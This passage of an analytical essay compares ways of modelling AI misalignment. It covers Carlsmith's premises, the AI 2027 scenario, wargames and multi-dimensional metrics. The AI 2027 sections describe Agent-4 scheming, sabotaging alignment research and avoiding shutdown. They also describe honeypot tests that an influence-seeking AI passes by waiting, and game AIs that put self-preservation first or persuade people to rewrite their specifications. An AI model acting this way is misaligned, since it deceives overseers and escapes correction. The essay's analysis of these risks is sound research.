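This detail is lost when someone quotes only the product. Carlsmith's 2022 note, for example, revises the total without giving new figures for the premises. Raising either the third or the fifth premise from 40 to 80 per cent would bring the total to 10.3 per cent. Raising the third would be a reason to spend more on alignment research, while raising the fifth would be a reason to prepare to contain AI systems that have already caused harm. He may instead have become nearly certain of the first two premises. Setting both at 100 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9 per cent, without any change in how hard he thinks alignment is.

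Carlsmith discusses several problems with long chains of premises. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too low a probability. For example, someone who gives all six premises 60 per cent gets an overall probability of 4.7 per cent. If the truth of the first premise should have raised each of the others to 80 per cent, the correct figure is almost 20 per cent. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Carlsmith checked this by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that this was much of a test, because he was already used to the longer version.

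The total is also unstable. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He offered the figures mainly so that people could disagree with them productively, and the separate premises are more useful for that than the total, although this instability seems to support the complaint that splitting one disputed number into several only makes a guess look more precise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers some of the premises separately. An appendix matches Carlsmith's premises with the review's own, slightly different claims and marks which ones the review covers. Researchers can collect evidence about whether capable, misaligned systems seek power without first agreeing on the chance of catastrophe.

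Carlsmith's premises divide the path to disaster more finely than they divide alignment. They don't specify what a power-seeking system would use its power for. They also leave out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people or a misaligned system does fatal harm without seeking power.

### What the AI wants in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. A document called the Spec sets out how OpenBrain's AIs should behave, but their training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks.

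AI 2027 specifies how each generation of AI is aligned. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, although it flatters people and repeats the company's official line. Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, and it is honest only about things the training process could check. Agent-4 knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. It wants to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

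A score between 0 and 1 could rank the three systems, but it would not capture how each one treats its successor. Agent-3 makes some effort to align Agent-4 with the Spec. It fails because it can't judge whether it has succeeded and because the decision-makers won't give up much performance for safety. If the race continues, Agent-4 aligns its own successor with itself. Better methods for controlling what an AI wants would therefore be helpful if Agent-3 used them but harmful if Agent-4 did.

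*AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a supplement by the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains where these goals came from. It lists six kinds of goal that a system like Agent-3 might have and gives three of the authors' estimates for each. Each estimate is the percentage chance that the goal will feature prominently in the true explanation of the system's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100.

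| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written specification | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Doing what the developers intended | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| A distorted version of either | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Getting rewarded in training | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Things that went along with reward, such as power or resources | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Something else | 50 | 90 | 50 |

An experiment with a small neural network illustrates the fifth kind. Researchers trained the network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. In training, going to the corner had worked as well as looking for cheese, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which of the two the network had learned.

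The authors disagree most about reward, which Kokotajlo considers ten times as likely as Larsen does to be prominent. This matters for tests that use a *honeypot*, a staged opportunity to misbehave. Kokotajlo notes that a savvy team should be able to expose an AI that cares only about reward by rewarding it for something that plainly violates the Spec. An AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass up that reward and wait.

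Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its system is misaligned, and that honeypots catch 90 per cent of reward-seekers but only 10 per cent of influence-seekers. If the 20 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance of a reward-seeker and a 5 per cent chance of an influence-seeker, a clean test result reduces the chance of misalignment to 7 per cent. If the split is reversed, the same result reduces it only to 15 per cent. A developer that accepts a 10 per cent risk would deploy the system in the first case but not in the second. These detection rates are invented, but the split affects how much a clean result lowers the risk whenever a test catches one kind of misaligned AI more easily than another.

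Goals can also be mixed. In a *weighted compromise*, an AI balances two goals in every situation, as a person might give a tenth of their income to charity and spend the rest on themselves. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest. For example, it might pursue reward in 95 per cent of situations but obey the Spec in the 5 per cent where the Spec is explicit. A tester who only tried explicit prohibitions would find it perfectly obedient. All three authors put the chance that if-else compromises will be prominent at 80 per cent or more. Their estimates for weighted compromises range from 40 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 90 per cent (Larsen).

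### Two endings

The story splits into two endings when people at OpenBrain notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research. China is only a few months behind, having stolen Agent-2, and a committee of officials and company managers has to vote on whether to slow down. Lifland summarised both endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

If the committee keeps racing, misaligned AIs spread through the company and the government. The United States and China later agree to build a joint AI that follows the goals of both countries' systems, without knowing that both systems are misaligned. In 2030, once the AIs can survive without people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and the method works. The two countries make a similar deal, but this time only China's AI is misaligned, and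 the story ends well.

Agent-4's goals explain the order of events. One of its goals is to survive, so it has no reason to attack while it still depends on people to run power stations and factories. In the race games of the previous section, any disaster happens as soon as somebody wins. In AI 2027, more than two years pass between Agent-4's arrival and the attack, and a government that expected such a delay could plan to use it.

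But the goals may affect the plot more than the outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the writers consider the bad ending overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, and that the biological weapon is only one way it might happen. If they are right, two yes-or-no facts are enough to predict the ending, namely whether each country's AI is aligned. Lifland also put the chance that an AI would have the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, so a government that prepared only for Agent-4 would probably be preparing for the wrong AI.

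Critics can check a named goal against the AI's behaviour, even if the goal is unlikely. One reader asked why Agent-4, if it wants to avoid shutdown, does so little to stop the committee from restricting it. It could have left itself a hidden way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal it, or leaked damaging facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. One of the scenario's writers called this the best objection so far, but replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research and poor at office politics, and that an early escape would have been very risky. Critics could not test a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe in this way, because it implies nothing about what the AI will do next.

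The writers tried for a while to produce a happy ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but they could not find believable international politics that would allow that long a delay. In the ending they published, the slowdown lasts only a few months and the characters are never very confident that their fix has worked. How long alignment takes is a different quantity from the chance that it succeeds, and in this story the political obstacles depend on how long it takes.

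### Giving the AI a player

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario. The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one session with about a dozen people. Others played the US President and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the project guided the game. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in AI 2027.

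Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation before the good of humanity. This is a random draw, like rolling against a probability of misalignment, but it gave Adler a motive to act on. An AI with that motive can cooperate with people as long as they don't threaten it, so the other players' behaviour affects how dangerous it is.

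Another participant played in two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players behaved as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

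The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, its alternative is to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China is glad to take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has little to offer a leading country that isn't worried. In the second game, even partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to act. These reasons would apply to many kinds of misaligned AI, and a race game with one alignment parameter could represent most of them.

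The AI's goals mattered more to how the humans lost. The exercise draws them from a distribution that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. In the second game, the AI sought power strongly but within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. An umpire with a single probability could have ruled that the tests failed, but the players would not have learned which test was missing. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

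The AI also wanted to follow its written specification, for which the players used OpenAI's real one as a guide. It put principles such as human rights first, followed by obedience to its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before anyone else uses it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict.

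AI advice was another danger. Past a certain level of capability, every important player needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The participant concluded that a misaligned AI that still follows its specification and accepts correction can become dangerous through persuasion, because the people it has influenced rewrite the specification to match its values. A measure of only how well the AI follows its specification would show no decline. Governments might guard against this by limiting how much officials who can change the specification rely on the AI's advice, but the designers of a model that draws alignment once at the start would have no reason to include that option.

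### Games that give safety a score

Other exercises have produced useful results without naming the AI's goals. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about competition to build advanced AI. One pattern in these games was that races destabilised the world around them.

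The game grew out of more than 30 earlier events. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes how it first worked. Players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. One of these games ended in 2035 with reports that someone had built AGI and that sources put their confidence in its safety at anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Players in that position have a very uncertain alignment parameter and no idea what the system would do if it were unsafe.

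The eight roles in a more structured version are two senior officials each from the United States and China and two executives each from Alphabet and Tencent. Nobody plays the AI. Teams assign researchers to projects and roll one die per researcher to see whether a project succeeds. A single measure called "world chaos" combines various harmful side effects of AI.

This may be enough for studying how people behave in a race. In almost all the early games, players spent everything they could on more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Avin and colleagues also found that cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and was easier to establish early or when players saw a common threat. These findings are about officials and executives, who could be tempted or frightened by the AI without knowing its goals.

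A wargame that gives the AI a team has to define what that team represents. About 40 people tested one such game in Berkeley, with three of them playing "The AI". Some players could not tell whether those three represented a superintelligent machine or human criminals misusing powerful models. The other players would need different defences against each.

In 2026, language models replaced the human players in an open-source simulation. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that made them, and each turn represents a year. Companies can choose from seven actions, including buying computing power, lobbying their government and reducing a rival's influence, but none of the seven is safety research. A jury of three language models gives each company an alignment score from 0 to 100 for its behaviour that turn.

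Unlike the alignment parameters in the previous section, this score rates a company's conduct, and a company could score well while losing control of its AI. The score also influences the behaviour it measures, because it counts towards each player's overall score. When the builders gave it more weight, the players communicated more honestly and held back in the race for computing power, whereas with less weight they concentrated on acquiring resources. The results therefore partly reflect the builders' choice of weights, which limits their use as evidence about how real companies behave.

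The simulation has some features of a profile, since each company and country has separate scores for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. But the players always tell the truth about their actions, so the simulation can't yet represent a deceptive AI. The models also don't reliably stay in character. DeepSeek consistently made its company more open and democratic than the assigned values implied, and the builders aren't sure why. If a designer had a language model play Agent-4, the model's own habits could affect the game in the same way.

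### How much a few games can show

A game of the AI Futures exercise takes six hours or more, so comparing six kinds of goal under two policies, with ten games for each combination, would take 120 games and at least 720 hours with a room full of people. Intelligence Rising took four years to run 43 games. Two games with different governments in charge are too few to show how often a power-seeking AI with ethical limits would win, or whether an AI with other goals would have done worse. But they are enough to show that such an AI can get past a particular kind of test, which is sufficient reason for a company to recheck its own tests.

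Facilitators' judgement is a more serious problem, because more games would not remove it. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and they hold a discussion after each game partly to challenge the facilitator's biases. In the AI Futures exercise, players have found that much depends on when the AI becomes superhumanly persuasive. A facilitator who decides this is setting a parameter, even if nobody writes it down. The participant in the two games was unsure that real AIs would ever be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If they aren't, they may never persuade people to rewrite a specification.

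Some evidence supports role-play, but that evidence comes from conflicts between people. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups who acted out the roles predicted the real decisions much more accurately. A person can play a president fairly well because both are human, but Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans than any of his. An exercise may therefore underestimate a hostile AI even if the designers have its goals right.

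The list of goals is also a modelling choice. One critic of the exercise expected the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because much of what an AI wants would come from its instructions rather than its training. Someone involved in the game replied that it included many small factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a handful of goals was a reasonable approximation. If computing power were spread more evenly, however, the same list would leave out most of the AIs that mattered.

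Kokotajlo and the other authors don't claim their list of goals is complete. They put the chance that "something else" will be prominent at 50, 90 and 50 per cent, so each of them thinks an important goal is at least as likely as not to fall outside the five they could describe. A wargame designer can't print "something else" on a player's card, and will tend to use the goals that are easiest to imagine, such as self-preservation or a desire for influence. A forecaster who uses a single probability of misalignment avoids this problem, because the number can include kinds of misalignment nobody has thought of.

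## The case for several dimensions

A list of named goals can only be as accurate as its designer's guesses about what an AI might want. Some researchers instead leave the AI's ultimate goals open and measure how far its preferences conflict with those of other parties, on which subjects, and how much harm the conflict does. They keep these measurements separate because an AI can serve one person well and another badly, or serve the same person well on one subject and badly on another.

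### Conflict between groups, area by area

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) treats misalignment as a property of a whole population of people and AI systems. It adapts a model of public controversy, which estimates how likely two randomly chosen people are to disagree about a topic.

In their version, each member of the population, human or AI, has at most one goal in each *problem area*. For any two goals, c is the probability that they are incompatible. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. Members also give each area a weight w between 0 and 1, according to how much they care about it. The overall score is the average, over all areas and all pairs of members, of

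c × √(w₁ × w₂).

Suppose a town has six residents and four delivery robots. The residents share one set of goals and the robots share another, so conflict arises only between a resident and a robot. About 53 per cent of possible pairs contain one of each. The conflict between their goals is 0.9 over the use of the pavement, 0.3 over noise and 0 over parking. If everyone gives every area full weight, misalignment is 0.48 for the pavement, 0.16 for noise and 0 for parking. The overall score, the average of the three, is 0.21.

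If the robots give the pavement a weight of only 0.25, the pavement score halves to 0.24, because the square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5. The overall score falls to 0.13, even though the robots may be blocking the pavement as much as before. If their weight were zero, the conflict would not count towards the score at all. That is a strange result for anyone worried about an AI that destroys something people value because it doesn't care about it.

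One case study in the paper involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, all three want roughly compatible things, and Kierans and colleagues set every conflict at 0.1. Late at night, the recommender steers the customer towards clearance holiday items, which the customer doesn't need and later returns. For household goods, they set the conflict at 0.9 between customer and recommender, 0.5 between customer and retailer, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. With their weights, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, or 0.26 overall. The obvious remedy is to change how the system recommends household goods and leave the groceries alone, but nobody could work that out from the overall score alone.

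The measure also ignores power, which is a more serious limitation for strategists. It gives every member of the population an equal chance of being picked, so a single AI in total conflict with 999 people who agree with one another produces a misalignment score of 0.002. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention that some members could be counted more heavily, but they advise against it because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly. That is a good reason when the question is whose wishes an AI neglects, but in a race game or a wargame the lone AI might be the most powerful player.

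### Goals, competence and cooperation

Two people can each have an AI that serves them perfectly and still both end up badly off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies how this happens. In a *delegation game*, each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the Autobahn and a road along the beach. A car alone on the Autobahn gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the Autobahn, congestion leaves them with 3 each, and if both take the beach road, they get nothing. Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. This is a failure of cooperation. If one of the passengers would rather see the sea, there is also a failure of control,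 because the car is pursuing something its passenger doesn't want.

Sourbut and colleagues divide both kinds of failure into alignment and capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| One agent and its principal | How similar are their preferences? | How close does the agent come to its own best response? |
| All the agents together | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another? | How much of the possible gain from cooperating do they achieve? |

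To measure individual alignment, they list the payoffs that the principal and the agent would each get from every possible outcome. They then shift and rescale both lists to a standard size, since the same preferences can appear on different scales, and calculate

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two lists).

The score is 1 if the agent's and principal's preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. With the distance used in the experiments, the score is 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their payoffs. An agent scores 0.78 if this correlation is 0.9, and 0.29 if the payoffs are uncorrelated. So a modeller who used this score could not treat 0.78 as a 78 per cent chance of safety, or as 78 per cent of the value the principal hoped for.

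Individual capability measures where an agent's response falls between its worst possible response (0) and its best (1). Collective capability uses a similar scale, which runs from the worst stable result of selfish play to the best total the agents could reach. Two otherwise competent cars that averaged 3.5 would score 0.5 on collective capability, halfway from 3 to 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Their proof concerns possible games, and real AI systems may fill only a small part of that space.

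Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Let L be the gap between the best average payoff the n principals could have had and the one they get. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i with its principal, m̂ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. Inside the square brackets, w* is the best average the agents could reach, w₀ is the worst they would get from competent selfish play, and w_ε is the worst they would get if they also made mistakes. The first part of the bracket is the loss from incompetence, and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate, which falls to zero when collective capability, CC, is 1. The factor r converts from the agents' scale to the principals', and R is a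 remainder discussed below.

The terms add up, so removing one leaves the others in place. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly competent, yet the only stable outcome loses almost all the value that separates the best result from the worst. A government that spent its whole budget on aligning its own AI could still end up in such a game with another country's equally well-aligned AI. It could compare alignment research with, say, a protocol that lets the two systems make binding agreements only if its model represented both.

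Even perfect alignment and perfect capabilities guarantee only that the result is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last concert ticket, which is worth 100 to Ana and 20 to Ben. Each has an assistant that wants its owner to get the ticket, so both assistants are perfectly aligned. But Ana's assistant rates Ana getting the ticket at 1, Ben's assistant rates Ben getting it at 10, and the assistants cooperate by maximising their combined rating. Ben therefore gets the ticket, and 80 units of value are lost. The remainder R covers this sort of mismatch and disappears if the agents' preferences are as strong, relative to one another, as their principals' are.

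The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, which may be far above the actual loss. Sourbut and colleagues checked it on random games with between ten and a thousand outcomes, changing one measure at a time. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability in the small games, probably because coordinating was easy. The limit was looser in the larger games. A strategist could therefore use this work to choose which quantities to model separately, but probably not to forecast the loss.

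*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes values from competence, for a single principal deciding whether to delegate a decision to an agent. It separates the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its *reach*, meaning the options and situations open to it. A principal willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent with nearly perfect alignment, but one who delegates only one type of decision may do well with a misaligned agent. For example, people pay a financial adviser higher fees than they would like because the adviser picks better investments. Reach can help or hurt, since a more capable system may find better options but may also get its principal into more dangerous situations. In most race games, the AI is either safe or catastrophic once somebody wins, which amounts to assuming that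 the winner delegates everything. A model in which countries could delegate logistics but not weapons would need separate numbers for alignment and competence.

It is hard to know where to stop dividing alignment into dimensions. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) splits an agent's performance again, into how far it falls short of the best possible action and how far it falls short of the best action its principal could have got it to take. Only the second shortfall gives the principal a reason to lie to the agent about what they want. Across 60,000 random games, the second shortfall was strictly smaller than the first in 58 per cent of cases. The distinction matters to someone designing a bidding assistant, but it would be hard to justify in a model of whether two superpowers should pause.

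### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, divides the subject by the source of the failure. The division comes from the economics of delegation, where an employee may let an employer down because they want different things or because the employer can't see what the employee is doing. LaCroix proposes three axes:

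- *Objectives*: how well the goal in the system's training or programming captures what its principal really wants.
- *Information*: how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- *Principals*: how many different parties have a stake in the system, and how far their interests diverge.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The police want to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime directly, so developers train the system on past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where the police have been, so the system sends more officers to districts that already had many, and those officers make more arrests there. The objective is a poor stand-in for the real aim. The information is also poor, because the biased data make the mistake look like a confirmed prediction. The residents harmed most also have the least power to correct it.

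LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, but means only that they are separate in analysis. In practice, each affects the others. For example, consulting more of the people a system affects may make the choice of principals fairer but the objective harder to write down. A simulation with three independent sliders would miss these effects, because users could improve one axis without worsening the others.

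The axes also have no units. LaCroix offers them for diagnosing failures and doesn't say what halfway along any of them would mean, so a modeller would have to invent the scales. The information axis may not belong in an alignment profile, because a system that nobody can inspect might still behave exactly as its principals wish. A strategic model could instead represent the difficulty of inspecting a system as lower test accuracy, which a government can pay to improve without changing the AI's objectives.

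The third axis makes every alignment score relative because, according to LaCroix, a system is only ever aligned with some particular principal or group. LaCroix argues that "solving" alignment for everyone at once makes no sense for a sufficiently complex system, and expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and affect more people. LaCroix contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow task and few parties with conflicting interests in it. If LaCroix is right, one number would describe a specialised scientific tool fairly well, but would be less accurate for the general systems in most strategic models.

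### A metric for games

Game theorists have names for the two extremes. In a *common-payoff* game the players always win or lose together, and in a *constant-sum* game one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with the AI researcher Alex Turner, tried to find a number for every game in between, and described the attempt in *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*.

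Under one proposal, the alignment number should be highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum games. It should also behave consistently when the scale of the payoffs changes, since measuring a prize in cents instead of dollars doesn't change what anybody wants. A stricter version of this requirement allows each player's scale to change separately.

Their candidate compares the best total the players can achieve together with the total they would have if each could somehow get their own favourite outcome at the same time:

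α = (highest possible sum of payoffs) − (sum of each player's highest possible payoff).

α is zero when one outcome is best for everybody and negative otherwise. For the two cars, the best total payoff is 6 + 2 = 8 and the payoffs from their favourite outcomes add up to 6 + 6 = 12, so α is −4. Sourbut and colleagues use the same gap, averaged over the players, and prove that it shrinks as the players' preferences become more alike.

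Stavrianos and Turner calculated α for two standard games. In their prisoner's dilemma, the best total payoff is 4 and the players' highest individual payoffs add up to 6, so α is −2. In matching pennies, where one player wins a penny from the other, the best total is 0 and the highest individual payoffs add up to 2, so α is again −2. They point out that the match is a coincidence of the payoffs they picked. Still, a mediator couldn't tell from α alone whether the players could both gain from an enforceable agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or had nothing to agree about, as in matching pennies.

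The number also depends on the units, since multiplying every payoff by ten turns −2 into −20. It is sensitive even to outcomes that will never happen. Adding an outcome to the prisoner's dilemma in which the first player won 100 and the second lost 100 would lower α from −2 to −99, even if neither player would ever choose it. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledged such weaknesses and did not claim to have found the "one true alignment metric".

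A single number for a whole game also can't show when alignment is one-sided. If one player always cooperates and the other always betrays, the first serves the second's interests and gets nothing in return. A game with n players has n(n − 1) such one-way relationships, so a five-player game has 20.

### What an average hides

Researchers who measure several dimensions often combine them into one score at the end, which can hide the differences between them. Kierans and colleagues ran simulations with different levels of conflict in different areas. In one, a single area had a conflict level of 0.5. In another, three areas had levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cases with the same average level gave similar overall scores, however unevenly the conflict was spread.

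They present this as a strength because the score captures the total effect of many conflicts. It happens because they use an ordinary average, which they chose partly so that "equal increases and decreases in different areas cancel out". Whether that is desirable depends on how the reader plans to use the score.

In the town with the delivery robots, conflict levels of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 gave an overall score of 0.21. A second town with levels of 0.4 in all three areas would have the same score. If each council could afford only one measure, a set of robot lanes that ends all conflict over the pavement, the lanes would reduce misalignment from 0.21 to 0.05 in the first town but only to 0.14 in the second. They might be worth building in one town and not the other, so the overall score is not enough to make this decision, even though it came from a detailed model.

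Other ways of combining the scores penalise an uneven profile. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores AI models on seven dimensions and takes the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores together and takes the seventh root. With three dimensions, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 both have an ordinary average of 0.63, but their geometric means are 0.43 and 0.63 respectively. The geometric mean drops sharply when one score is very low, but it doesn't show which dimension is weak, and a zero in even a trivial dimension makes the whole score zero.

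An average can also hide a serious conflict among minor ones. Kierans and colleagues' other case study, of self-driving cars and pedestrians in a driving simulator, covers eight problem areas, from hitting a pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. They found that overall misalignment stayed low almost all the time, even when they assumed total conflict in every area, because most of the weights were low. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, their weights give a score of about 0.35 for pedestrian collisions alone, but about 0.11 when the other seven areas are averaged in. Someone could make the score look more reassuring by adding more areas that nobody cares about.

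### Who sets the weights

Any combined score needs weights, and the weights are rarely facts about the AI. Kierans and colleagues took the car's weights from the simulator's penalties for each kind of accident or violation, but they had to estimate the pedestrians' weights. Sourbut and colleagues also have to choose weights, even within a single measure, because their distance between two sets of preferences can count some outcomes more than others. They give every possible outcome some weight, including those that competent agents would never reach, so that the alignment score doesn't depend on how well the agents play.

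If two AI systems each beat the other on at least one dimension, the weights used to combine the dimensions into one score can always be chosen to put either system first. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks governments on how prepared they are for the possibility of conscious AI, quotes the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that an index without rigorous checks can be "constructed to tell any story". When its developers gave all their categories equal weight, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) was less stable. Changing the weights and switching between an ordinary and a geometric mean each made an important difference to some countries, mainly in the middle of the table.

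*StoreBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models run a shop, shows the same pattern for AI systems. It combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity, using three different sets of weights. The top four models ranked the same under all three. But Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 with the standard weights, and trailed it by 0.608 to 0.619 when reliability counted for more.

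Stable rankings are less reassuring in a strategic model, which usually compares a score with a threshold. Suppose a shop owner would only use an AI model that scored above 0.65. Claude Opus 4.8 came second both with the standard weights and on business results alone, but it would pass on the first measure at 0.668 and fail on the second at 0.573. Similarly, if a government paused AI development whenever an alignment score fell below a threshold, its policy could change because an analyst revised the weights, even if the AI stayed the same.

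Every added dimension also needs evidence. With five dimensions and three possible values for each, a modeller has 243 combinations to run and ten correlations between pairs of dimensions to estimate. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who sees only what agents do can't tell what more or less capable agents would have achieved. But they assumed that the observer could see samples of both the principal's and the agent's payoffs. With a real AI system, nobody can observe the agent's true preferences, and a deceptive system would misreport them, so alignment could be harder to estimate than capability.

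Adding dimensions also makes it harder for the people and systems involved to agree. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* models alignment as a group of humans and AIs trying to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Once either the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power can eliminate the communication overhead. This is a reason to keep the list short when training an AI, but it isn't evidence that a short list accurately describes the trained AI.

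### Ranges instead of weights

Supporters of several dimensions can answer much of this by reporting the dimensions separately. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test of how well people can govern robots and other physical AI systems, includes a combined score with equal weights but acknowledges that those weights have no empirical basis. It recommends publishing each dimension's score beside the total, recalculating the ranking with at least three sets of weights, and reporting any systems that change places. If none do, the weights matter little for that comparison; otherwise, the ranking depends on a value judgement.

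A strategist can even drop the weights altogether. Suppose Ledger, the city's bill-paying system, might steal or pay forged invoices, and the analyst knows only that each fault has a probability between 1 and 9 per cent. Besides the 10-million-dollar control against theft, the city can buy a 15-million-dollar control in which clerks check the invoices. If it buys both, it gains 75 million whichever faults Ledger has. Every other option has a lower expected gain throughout the range; the theft control alone, for example, brings at most 69 million. The city can therefore choose both controls without knowing the exact probability of either fault or deciding how much honesty matters compared with gullibility.

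If the clerks cost 40 million instead, buying both controls brings only 50 million. The theft control alone is then better if the chance of gullibility is below about 1.9 per cent, and both are better if it is above. The analyst still has no single score for Ledger, but knows to test it for gullibility next. Testing for theft would waste money, since the city should buy the theft control anyway.

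Ranges don't always give such a clear answer. Without the clerks, the city would have to choose between the theft control and not buying Ledger, and the range for gullibility is too wide to settle that choice. Analysts can also still tune the result through the ranges and scenarios they choose, though readers can spot an extreme scenario more easily than an odd set of weights. If analysts let every dimension vary independently, they may include combinations that never occur, such as a system that is scrupulously honest with its operator and deceives everyone else. Whether to rule those out depends on how the dimensions of alignment vary together in real systems.

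## Do the parts of alignment rise and fall together?

If honest AI systems also tended to resist manipulation and accept correction, an analyst could measure one of these qualities and infer the others, and a single number would lose little information. Mixed cases, such as a system that was honest with its operator but deceived everyone else, would be rare enough to ignore. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how strongly such qualities correlate in real systems. Two found that most of the variation lay along a single dimension, while the other found that less than a third did.

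### Counting dimensions

Suppose the city tests ten versions of Ledger for honesty and for skill at spotting forged invoices. The *correlation* between the two scores can be anything from −1 to 1. At 1, the scores always rise together, in exact proportion. At 0, a version's honesty doesn't help predict how many forgeries it will catch. At −1, one score falls whenever the other rises.

For larger sets of tests, statisticians calculate *principal components*, which are weighted totals of all the scores. They choose the weights so that the first component accounts for as much of the variation between systems as possible, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If the correlation between Ledger's two scores is 0.8, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and the second for 10 per cent, whereas if the correlation is 0, each accounts for half.

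Effective dimensionality turns these shares into a count. If the components account for shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, it is

1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

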